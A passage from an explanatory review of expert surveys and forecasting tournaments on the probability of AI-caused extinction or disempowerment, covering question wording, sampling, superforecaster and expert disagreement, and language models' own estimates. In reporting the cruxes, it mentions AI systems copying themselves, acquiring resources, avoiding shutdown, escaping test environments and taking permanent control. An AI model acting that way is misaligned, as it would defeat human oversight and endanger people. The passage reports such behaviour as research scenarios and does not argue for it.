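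In the published version of the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, depending on the version of the question. If the share was already at least 38% in 2023, a net shift of about 13 respondents in 100 would have been enough to bring it to the 2024 figure of 51%. Part of the shift may also reflect differences between the people sampled rather than changes of mind.

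The new figures were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. They reflect researchers' views at the end of 2024, before most of the events that brought extinction into the news in 2026.

### Changing the question

The three versions of the question should have produced answers in a predictable order. One version covered only the next 100 years. In 2023 its median matched that of the general question, and its mean was slightly lower (14.4% against 16.2%), as expected for a shorter period. A commenter on *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, a LessWrong discussion, thought the time limit explained some of the difference between versions, but found it far-fetched that much of the risk lay more than a century away.

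The remaining version asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control future AI systems. This is one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so it cannot be more likely than the outcome in general, yet respondents gave it higher probabilities. The 51% who gave at least 10% in 2023 must have been answering this version, because the median cannot be 5% if more than half of the answers are 10% or higher. Describing a specific cause apparently made the outcome seem more plausible, an error psychologists have found in many other settings. The difference suggests that a few words can move the typical answer from 5% to 10%.

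Wording had a much larger effect on the researchers' predictions of when AI will match human ability. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, would arrive by 2042. When the question was about machines able to automate every occupation, the date was 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts does not know why the two dates are 56 years apart, though differences in the definitions may contribute.

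The same people answered the extinction question, which is even further from their daily work. If a change in wording can move their forecasts of AI progress by half a century, a difference of five percentage points between two groups' estimates of catastrophe may have little to do with what the groups believe.

Critics also object that the main question is leading. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the framing of the extinction question. Respondents asked for the probability of an outcome may assume that it is a serious possibility and hesitate to answer zero. Portfolio cites another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. This does not refute the AI Impacts result, because a researcher can think that extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more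 about a current problem such as fraud. But it does show that a median of 5% or 10% is compatible with a profession that seldom thinks about extinction unless asked.

Researchers who consider the risk substantial also disagree about what to do. In the 2024 survey, 34% said they would be most optimistic about the next five years if AI progress sped up, 34% if it slowed down, and 29% if it continued at its current pace. But 72% wanted more research on AI safety.

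The answer format can influence a survey's result as much as the question. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, found that changing the format moved the public's estimates by orders of magnitude. People tend to give whole numbers when asked for a percentage, so someone who thinks an event is extremely unlikely, but does not want to call it impossible, may write 1%. The same person might complete the phrase "1 in …" with a million, a probability ten thousand times lower, to express the same vague feeling that the event almost certainly won't happen.

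Professional researchers are presumably more comfortable with small numbers than the public is, so the effect on them may be weaker. It should also matter more for low answers, since a person who says 1% might mean one in a million, but a person who says 25% is unlikely to. The lower part of the AI Impacts distribution is therefore a much less reliable guide to exact probabilities than the upper part.

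### Who answers

For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at one of six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, or about 10%, and 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. People who were already frightened of AI may have been more willing to respond, which could have skewed the results.

If researchers who would give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the 51% among respondents would correspond to about 34% of all the researchers invited. For the true share to be as low as 10%, the worried researchers would have had to respond at more than nine times the rate of the others. The low response rate leaves room for a large error, but concern about catastrophe would be rare among these researchers only if self-selection were extreme.

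*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that a check of participation in the 2023 survey found similar response rates across most groups. This is reassuring about characteristics that the organizers can look up for everyone, such as where a person works, but the check cannot show whether those who answered hold different opinions from those who ignored the email. Katja Grace, who led all four surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people have underestimated how robust the method is, perhaps partly because her 2022 description of it was brief.

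The bias could also be in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys of experts may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. People rarely spend a career on a technology they expect to fail or do great harm. But researchers can be optimistic about what AI will be able to do without being optimistic about its consequences, and those who expect rapid progress may worry more as a result.

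Portfolio reports that AI Impacts' sample also probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses to find people to invite. These researchers know the most about the newest systems and have the strongest financial reasons to keep working on them, so it is hard to guess whether including more of them would raise or lower the median.

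Smaller surveys have the same difficulties and more random error. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century. Even for a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points in either direction. The result is compatible with the 51% that AI Impacts found but adds little to it.

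Interview collections involve even more selection. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series in which the nonprofit Palisade Research interviewed current and former employees of the largest AI companies. Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts, and it acknowledges that people with something to say were more likely to agree and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews can explain why particular insiders are afraid, but they are not a sound basis for estimating what share of insiders are.

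### Specialists in existential risk

People who work on existential risk give much higher estimates than AI researchers in general do. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organizers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

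An audience at Harvard University gave even higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the organizers surveyed attendees before the event about the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment. The median answer was in the 40–60% range.

| Who answered | When | Outcome and period | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% | 16.2% |
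| AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 10% | 18.3% |
| Summit attendees | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34.1% |
| Harvard event audience | Late 2025 or early 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% | 50.5% |

The summit attendees gave higher figures than the researchers, even though the summit question covered a shorter period, which should have lowered the answers. The wording therefore cannot explain the difference, but the date may explain some of it. The attendees answered 14 months after the researchers in the last AI Impacts survey, and AI systems had become far more capable by then.

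Selection could account for all of the remaining difference. In the 2024 survey, half of the AI researchers gave 10% or more, and the median within that half was roughly the upper quartile of the whole sample, 25%. If only that half attended a meeting and gave the same answers, their median would match the summit's.

The two groups also differ at the low end, where about a quarter of the AI researchers answered 1% or less, while none of the 59 attendees answered below 5%. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% has little reason to make a career of existential security, and the organizers would have little reason to invite them.

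Safety specialists' greater worry does not show whether they or AI researchers in general are better informed. They may have been anxious before they joined the field and then spent their time among others who agreed. Or they may have started with ordinary opinions and become worried after studying the arguments more closely than most AI researchers have. Either history would produce the same survey results. Telling them apart would require recording people's estimates before they entered the field and following those who left as well as those who stayed.

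Like Alice and Bob, the attendees did not all mean the same thing by disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they did not think would necessarily be bad. Another would not have counted a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone.

The Harvard result is harder to interpret because several things changed at once. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and they picked a range instead of writing a number. The organizers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, which may have led people to leave out the effect of countermeasures. The paper lists these differences and the two years since the 2023 survey as possible reasons for the gap. The event does show that an organizer can easily gather an audience whose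 typical estimate is ten times that of published AI researchers in 2023.

A commenter on *existential risk from ai survey results*, which describes an earlier survey of people working on AI risk, suggested that knowing who had sent the survey might also have affected respondents' answers. The same commenter thought that people willing to make their answers public might have lower estimates than the rest. If so, the 59 public answers from the summit may understate the whole group's estimates, though nobody can check this without the others' answers.

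### Twenty-four risks and a lower threshold

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI-enabled weapons. The study, which the press usually attributes to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used the Delphi method. In each of three rounds, experts gave anonymous ratings and explained them, then saw what the others had written and could revise their own answers.

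For each risk, the experts divided their probabilities among five levels of harm between late 2025 and late 2030. Assuming that organizations and governments added no new measures against AI risks, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the highest level, "catastrophic". The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. The second highest was 16.6%, for competition between developers and between states.

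These percentages look higher than the AI Impacts medians and cover a much shorter period, but "catastrophic" had a far lower threshold. It meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of financial damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as a global collapse of democracy. Forecasting panels usually set the threshold at the deaths of 10% of humanity, which is about 800 times a million deaths. Extinction would be about 8,000 times a million deaths.

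The financial threshold is lower still. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion, so a single AI-caused disaster of that size would count as a catastrophe by this definition. Carlsmith's fourth premise required ten times as much damage, and he thought humanity would have a better-than-even chance of keeping control of its future even after that. An expert could, without contradiction, put the probability of a $100 billion AI-enabled cyberattack by 2030 at 20% and the probability of human extinction from AI at zero.

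Saeri and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. Experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm they found easiest to picture, and the thresholds for different kinds may not be equally serious. A permanent authoritarian regime, for example, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The researchers chose 10% only as a convenient line for comparing the risks, and small changes in the definitions could move some risks across it.

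Readers also can't add the 18 figures together, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, would belong to at least two of them. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. If they were different descriptions of the same few disasters, the total might be little more than 21.5%, the highest single figure. The study had no question about the overall probability, and readers can't calculate it from the results.

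Press reports have nevertheless set the study beside estimates of extinction. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* quotes Geoffrey Hinton's 10% chance that AI could kill everyone, then reports that more than 270 experts "assessed that there was a 10 per cent chance" of catastrophic harm. NDTV gives the study's definition, but the two 10% figures describe events of very different sizes. The article also reduces 18 separate results to a single probability.

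The experts in the study answered a second time on the assumption that people would take practical measures against each risk. The number of risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five, though all 24 stayed above 5%. Most published estimates are unclear about whether they allow for countermeasures, but this study gives figures both with and without them.

Its answers also differ as evidence from those of AI Impacts, because participants exchanged reasons across three rounds. This exchange can correct misunderstandings, and anonymity makes it harder to defer to famous colleagues. But because participants could influence each other, the final ratings do not amount to 272 independent confirmations if they are close together.

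### What separates high estimates from low ones

Surveys that collect only probabilities cannot explain why one researcher answers 1% and another 50%. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the reasons in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. They used several language models to extract each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, and then to sort the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgments.

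The interviews contained 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues paired each pessimistic conclusion with each optimistic one from a different speaker. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions were incompatible. The figure was 37% for AI's effect on jobs and 26% for its effect on human relationships. On these two topics, people on opposite sides were more often talking about different things.

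The speakers' disagreements about existential risk were mainly about forecasts and about causes and effects, and seldom about what AI can do today. For example, the paper compares Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist who considers the danger overstated, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who considers advanced AI impossible to control permanently. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and people to develop countermeasures along the way, as they have with earlier technologies. A personal AI assistant, for instance, could block attempts at manipulation much as a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy argues that guaranteed safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without an error for a century or more, and that humanity would get no second chance after a failure.

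Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable. Their disagreement is about how quickly AI systems will become more capable and whether people can recover from failures. Carlsmith and Soares's argument over warning shots was about much the same thing. Even if two people agree about every current AI system, one who expects small, visible failures and competent responses will give a much lower probability of catastrophe than one who expects the first serious failure to be irrecoverable.

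At the 2026 summit, attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. The correlation between expected date and probability was only −0.25, so differences in dates accounted for about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates. Most of the disagreement must have come from what attendees thought would happen once AGI existed, or from what they counted as disempowerment. But the dates varied fairly little, with half of the attendees giving a year between 2031 and 2036, so timing might matter more in a group with a wider range of expected dates.

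Koçak and colleagues found little sign that differences in values explain the debate over existential risk, but their method may miss some of these differences. They compared podcast guests' public statements, and the guests left more than 40% of their value judgments unstated, so language models had to infer them. Two human coders checked the extracted arguments for a sample of 30 speakers. The researchers also classified conclusions as optimistic or pessimistic without asking anyone for a probability. Values can greatly affect the probability people give, as they did in the superforecasters' and Carlsmith's answers to his last premise.

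## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Most people who answer a survey spend a few minutes on it and never learn whether they were right. A forecasting tournament pays participants to research the questions, write down their reasons, argue with one another and revise their answers, and it rewards accuracy. Rewarding accuracy works well when the question is who will win next year's election, but it is much harder when the question is whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, because the organizers can't wait that long to find out who was right.

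The largest attempt so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate or long-run risks in general. Its 172 questions ranged from the price of clean hydrogen in 2024 to human extinction by 2100. Participants first made forecasts alone and then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The two groups exchanged arguments only in the later stages. Each team summarized the reasons behind its members' forecasts, and the institute gave prizes for explanations that were persuasive and made other people's forecasts more accurate.

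Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe: more than 10% of people die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI extinction: fewer than 5,000 people remain | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

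The experts' medians come from only about 30 people. Their median for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', but their median for extinction by 2030 is 200 times as high. The two groups therefore disagreed about how soon AI could become so dangerous as well as how dangerous it would eventually be.

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%). But they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%), presumably because some people would survive almost any nuclear war. Despite the superforecasters' low estimates for AI, both groups gave it the largest share when the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks.

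### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

Tournaments often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If AI has not caused human extinction by 2100, the experts' 3% forecast would score 0.03², or 0.0009, and the superforecasters' 0.38% would score about 0.00001, both nearly perfect. Survival would also be very weak evidence about which group had been right, because the experts gave it a 97% chance and the superforecasters 99.62%. If AI did cause extinction, the experts would have the better score, but no one would be alive to calculate it or be rewarded for it.

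*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes forecasting tournaments as poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes too slowly and earlier events that reliably indicate the long-run outcome are hard to find.

The 2022 tournament instead used reciprocal scoring for every question about the years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer, with higher scores for closer predictions. The idea is that someone predicting careful forecasters has a reason to work out what the evidence supports, since the others will be doing the same. The organizers can pay people as soon as the tournament ends. In a randomized experiment, this method produced forecasts about as accurate as those from Brier scoring.

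However, reciprocal scoring also rewards people for predicting others' mistakes. If everyone underestimates a risk by the same amount, the person who best predicts their answers gets the top score without having to know the true risk.

In the tournament, people with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of catastrophe. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts by this measure, compared with 3% among all AI experts, but that top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' estimates. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' estimates. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may simply have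 known what their colleagues would say.

### The record on shorter questions

Another substitute is to score people on questions that resolve soon and give more weight to those who do well. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the actual results of four tests of AI ability.

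| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better, but they too had expected slower progress. A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, which allows a rough check of how much expecting faster progress would have raised the superforecasters' estimates of extinction. The superforecasters who answered had given a median of 0.225% for AI-caused extinction by 2100, and with this assumption they gave 1%. The experts went from 2% to 6%. The superforecasters' estimate thus rose considerably but was still far below the experts',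 which went from about nine times as high to six times as high even as the gap grew from under two percentage points to five. Part of the increase may also come from the wording, since the later question did not define extinction or specify that AI had to cause it.

Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The AI and climate experts were different people, but in both fields they expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did. As a result, the experts' forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate.

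Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants in either group could not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the present trend would continue. Many of the questions were about rare events or things that change slowly, which favors such rules. The same rules are of little use for judging extinction risk, because a prediction of no change would be right every year until extinction occurred.

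The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. This is a good reason to trust a group median over one person's forecast on short-range questions. It may help less with extinction, where people may share a mistaken assumption that averaging would not remove.

The institute found almost no relationship between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of catastrophe by 2100. If the accurate forecasters had agreed about long-term risk, their opinion would deserve extra weight. The finding does not prove that skill is irrelevant at long range, because a few dozen questions over three years measure skill only crudely and most participants were already good forecasters. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that most earlier evidence on human forecasting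 covers geopolitical questions up to two years ahead. On some types of question, experts forecasting 25 years ahead have beaten simple extrapolation from past frequencies, but they were much less accurate than at short range, and nobody has comparable evidence for forecasts 75 years ahead.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, and some will show more clearly which group was more accurate. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

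### Why debate changed few minds

The organizers had hoped that the groups would learn from each other, but months of discussion barely moved either side. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this easier to explain if the participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed than if they were methodically weighing the evidence. Confirming existing beliefs is easier when forecasts can't be proved wrong for decades. In support, the paper reports that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and that they overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. This is better evidence about the worried participants than about the superforecasters, who were just as hard to persuade.

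Participants offered more ordinary explanations in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One said that by the time the two groups met, everyone had been participating for months and nobody had to post in the forum anymore. Another never felt any connection with their team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. A third doubted that people could work through such complicated topics in a comment thread and had wanted to arrange calls.

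A commenter also cited dropout rates of 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters. Experts willing to spend months debating human extinction may be unusually open to strange ideas, perhaps including extinction by AI. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism community, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' 3% may therefore be higher than a broader group of specialists would have given, though the dropout rate alone cannot show this.

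### The search for cruxes

The institute tested some of these explanations in April and May 2023 through a smaller adversarial collaboration, in which people on opposite sides of a dispute work together to find out why they disagree. It published the results the next year. Eleven participants were skeptical of AI risk and eleven were concerned about it. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters from the tournament, and the concerned group included AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. Open Philanthropy funded the project, and its staff recommended participants for the concerned group.

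Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, debated online, and talked one-on-one in calls that a moderator usually led. The skeptics also questioned outside experts on AI risk. By the end, each side could summarize the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding those arguments is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

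Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate accounted for little of even this slight convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the reaction of governments and the public to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

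Rosenberg and colleagues defined existential catastrophe more narrowly than usual, as extinction or a collapse in which the world economy or population stays below a very low level for at least a million years. This excludes a future in which AI permanently takes control but billions of people live on. One concerned participant lowered their estimate because they had come to think such a takeover was more likely than a catastrophe that met the definition. But the definition explains only part of the gap. When the researchers asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the two groups' medians were 32% and 1%.

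The participants' main task was to find cruxes that would resolve by 2030. They and the organizers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organizers turned the best into forecasting questions. For each possible crux, participants estimated how likely it was to happen and how likely a catastrophe would be if it did. The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if it did not happen.

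A crux is valuable if it is reasonably likely to happen and would change a person's estimate a lot. Suppose someone who gives catastrophe a 25% chance thinks a crux is 20% likely, and would lower their estimate to 6.2% if it happened. If it did not happen, their estimate would have to rise to (25% − 0.2 × 6.2%) / 0.8, or about 29.7%, because the two estimates, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must average 25%. This crux is about as informative as the best question for a typical concerned participant.

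The same arithmetic limits how much a skeptic can expect to change their mind. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% can't coherently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it at 1% or higher. If they did, their current estimate should already be above 0.1%.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves autonomously, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median skeptic 1%. If it happened, the median skeptic would raise their estimate of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%. The median concerned participant's estimate of catastrophe would be 25% if it happened and about 23% if it did not. The two sides would remain more than 20 percentage points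 apart either way. By the researchers' measure, which compares a typical pair of opponents, the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

The two sides also differed on what evidence would change their estimates. If most people who had thought carefully about alignment came to agree on a theoretical solution, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 2%, but the median skeptic would not change theirs. Skeptics cared more about practical demonstrations, such as an AI system autonomously swinging an election, and about whether anyone was likely to develop weapons capable of killing everyone. Some events that feature heavily in public debate, such as average US economic growth of 4% a year to 2030 or a law requiring tests of AI systems before deployment, made no difference to the median member of either group.

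For each group, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. For the skeptics, these people were other superforecasters, and for the concerned group, they were well-known alignment researchers. Relying on trusted colleagues could be sensible, since a change in their views may reflect important new evidence. But it also means the two groups could keep disagreeing for as long as neither group's trusted colleagues changed their minds.

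Nearly all of the cruxes have 2030 deadlines, so the project cannot yet show which side's short-range expectations were more accurate. A crux can resolve before its deadline only if the answer is "yes". To resolve "yes", the METR question requires a finding that models have all three abilities outside a controlled test, so an AI system's escape from a test environment would not be enough by itself.

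### What the two sides still disagreed about

The two groups disagreed much less about a longer period and a wider range of outcomes. The researchers asked how likely it was that at least one of three things would happen in the next thousand years: extinction, a halving of the population because of misaligned AI, or a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10 because of AI. The concerned group said 40% and the skeptics said 30%.

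Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Many skeptics expected a long delay between AI that is better than people at most mental work and AI that can overpower them. Some argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that many tasks would still require humans. The skeptics' low probability for 2100 partly reflects the delay they expected, so it does not imply that AI is safe over the next few centuries.

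The groups also started from different historical comparisons. Skeptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human is extremely difficult. Concerned participants thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Each comparison relies on a reference class, a set of past events used to predict a new one, and neither fits AI well. For example, people design AI systems and can test and change them, whereas the mammals had no such control over humans.

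The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, but the skeptics doubted that these were much use for predicting the future. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, one reader suggested that this difference was inevitable, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a skeptic can point out that it never has. Another agreed but thought this did not help the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to persuade people with excellent forecasting records. The criticism is fair, but the superforecasters earned those records mainly on short-range political and economic questions, and they did worse than the experts on AI progress in the 2022 tournament.

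The skeptics also cared about the risk. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," and another thought that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%.

### A panel that answers repeatedly

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys the same panel over three years so researchers can compare forecasts as AI develops. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Its group of experts is broader than the 2022 tournament's.

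In the ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the institute asked how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe, here one that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. Panelists gave probabilities for two scenarios of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow one, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

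| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the risk as roughly five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. That is accurate for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is more than twelve. The panelists' main explanation was that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. The fivefold difference may not be due to speed alone, because panelists may also have considered the fiercer competition between companies or weaker regulation that could accompany rapid progress.

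Even with rapid progress, the panel's median of 10% by 2100 is below the 12% that AI experts gave for a similarly defined catastrophe in 2022. The two groups are very different, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean that experts have become less worried. The 2022 figure came from about 30 AI specialists in a tournament about existential risk, while the panel includes many economists and policy researchers. Such a difference in membership can easily change the median more than four years of developments in AI.

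Panelists considered a smaller disaster far more likely than a global catastrophe. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Panelists most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure. For a global catastrophe by the same date, the experts' median was 5% even with rapid AI progress. The death threshold for a global catastrophe, a tenth of humanity, is about 16 million times the 50 deaths used here, so the 62% cannot be used as the probability of a catastrophe, though it suggests that most panelists expect a serious warning first.

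Panelists disagreed about what such warnings would achieve. Some expected them to lead to protective rules before any disaster could kill 10% of humanity, much as Carlsmith had hoped that smaller failures would prompt a response. Panelists also disagreed about how much of the total risk of catastrophe comes from AI. In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a global catastrophe from any cause a 15% chance by 2100 and attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share was roughly 30%. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming involved in every route to catastrophe, while others saw the other dangers as largely separate from AI.

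The medians also leave out a great deal of uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the total variation in the panel's earlier forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to individual experts' own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts also fell far short of AI company leaders' predictions of imminent superintelligence. If the panel is underestimating AI progress, as both groups did in 2022, the figures for the rapid scenario may be more relevant than those for the slow one.

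Because the Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same panelists repeatedly, it can see whether new evidence changes their minds. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the first time it repeated a question, which it had originally asked in the summer of 2025. A change in the panel's estimates can show that panelists responded to events, but not that the new estimates are more accurate.

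Some of the panel's other forecasts will be easier to check. The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow, or to $70 billion if it is rapid. The median expert also gave a roughly 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, two of today's eight largest democratic economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

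That last forecast is directly relevant to the dispute over how well society will respond to danger. It was nearly tested on June 12, two days after the survey closed, when the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute decided that the suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released both models.

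## Estimates produced by language models

In the autumn of 2026, two research projects used language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe. These models can answer thousands of questions in a day at little cost, far more than a human panel would have the patience to answer.

### One question, 241 models

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Julian Kauk of the Friedrich Schiller University Jena in Germany used AI Impacts' general question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment word for word. He asked each model for a probability, a 90% interval around it, the most likely cause from a list of four, and an explanation of up to 150 words. The models had no web access and no other instructions. Many have settings that adjust how much step-by-step reasoning they do before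 answering, so Kauk ran each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered. The 3,330 calls cost about $35. His analysis covers 241 models from 33 developers.

At their default settings, the models gave a mean estimate of 10.2% and a median of 10.0%. The middle 90% of their estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the AI researchers who answered in 2023. Each model's estimate is an average over five runs. Almost half of the variation in single answers was due to chance differences between runs, so one answer from a chatbot is weak evidence of how that model differs from others.

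More expensive models gave higher estimates. Kauk used price as a rough measure of capability, and the estimate for a typical model rose from 7.0% at $0.03 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one) to 13.2% at $16. Models at any given price have become much more capable over time, so if more capable models recognized more danger, newer models should give higher estimates than older ones at the same price. Kauk found no clear sign of this, though the newer models agreed with each other more closely.

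Models from Chinese developers gave slightly higher estimates than those from American ones. Their odds were 25% higher, which would turn an answer of 10% into about 12%. The difference may be due to chance, since a joint test of all the regional differences in the estimates fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Extra reasoning hardly changed the estimates but raised the upper end of the models' intervals.

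Loss of control over AI was the main cause in 88% of the answers, and competition between developers or countries in another 10%. Deliberate misuse almost never appeared. The question's wording probably contributed to this result, because "permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" is close to a description of lost control.

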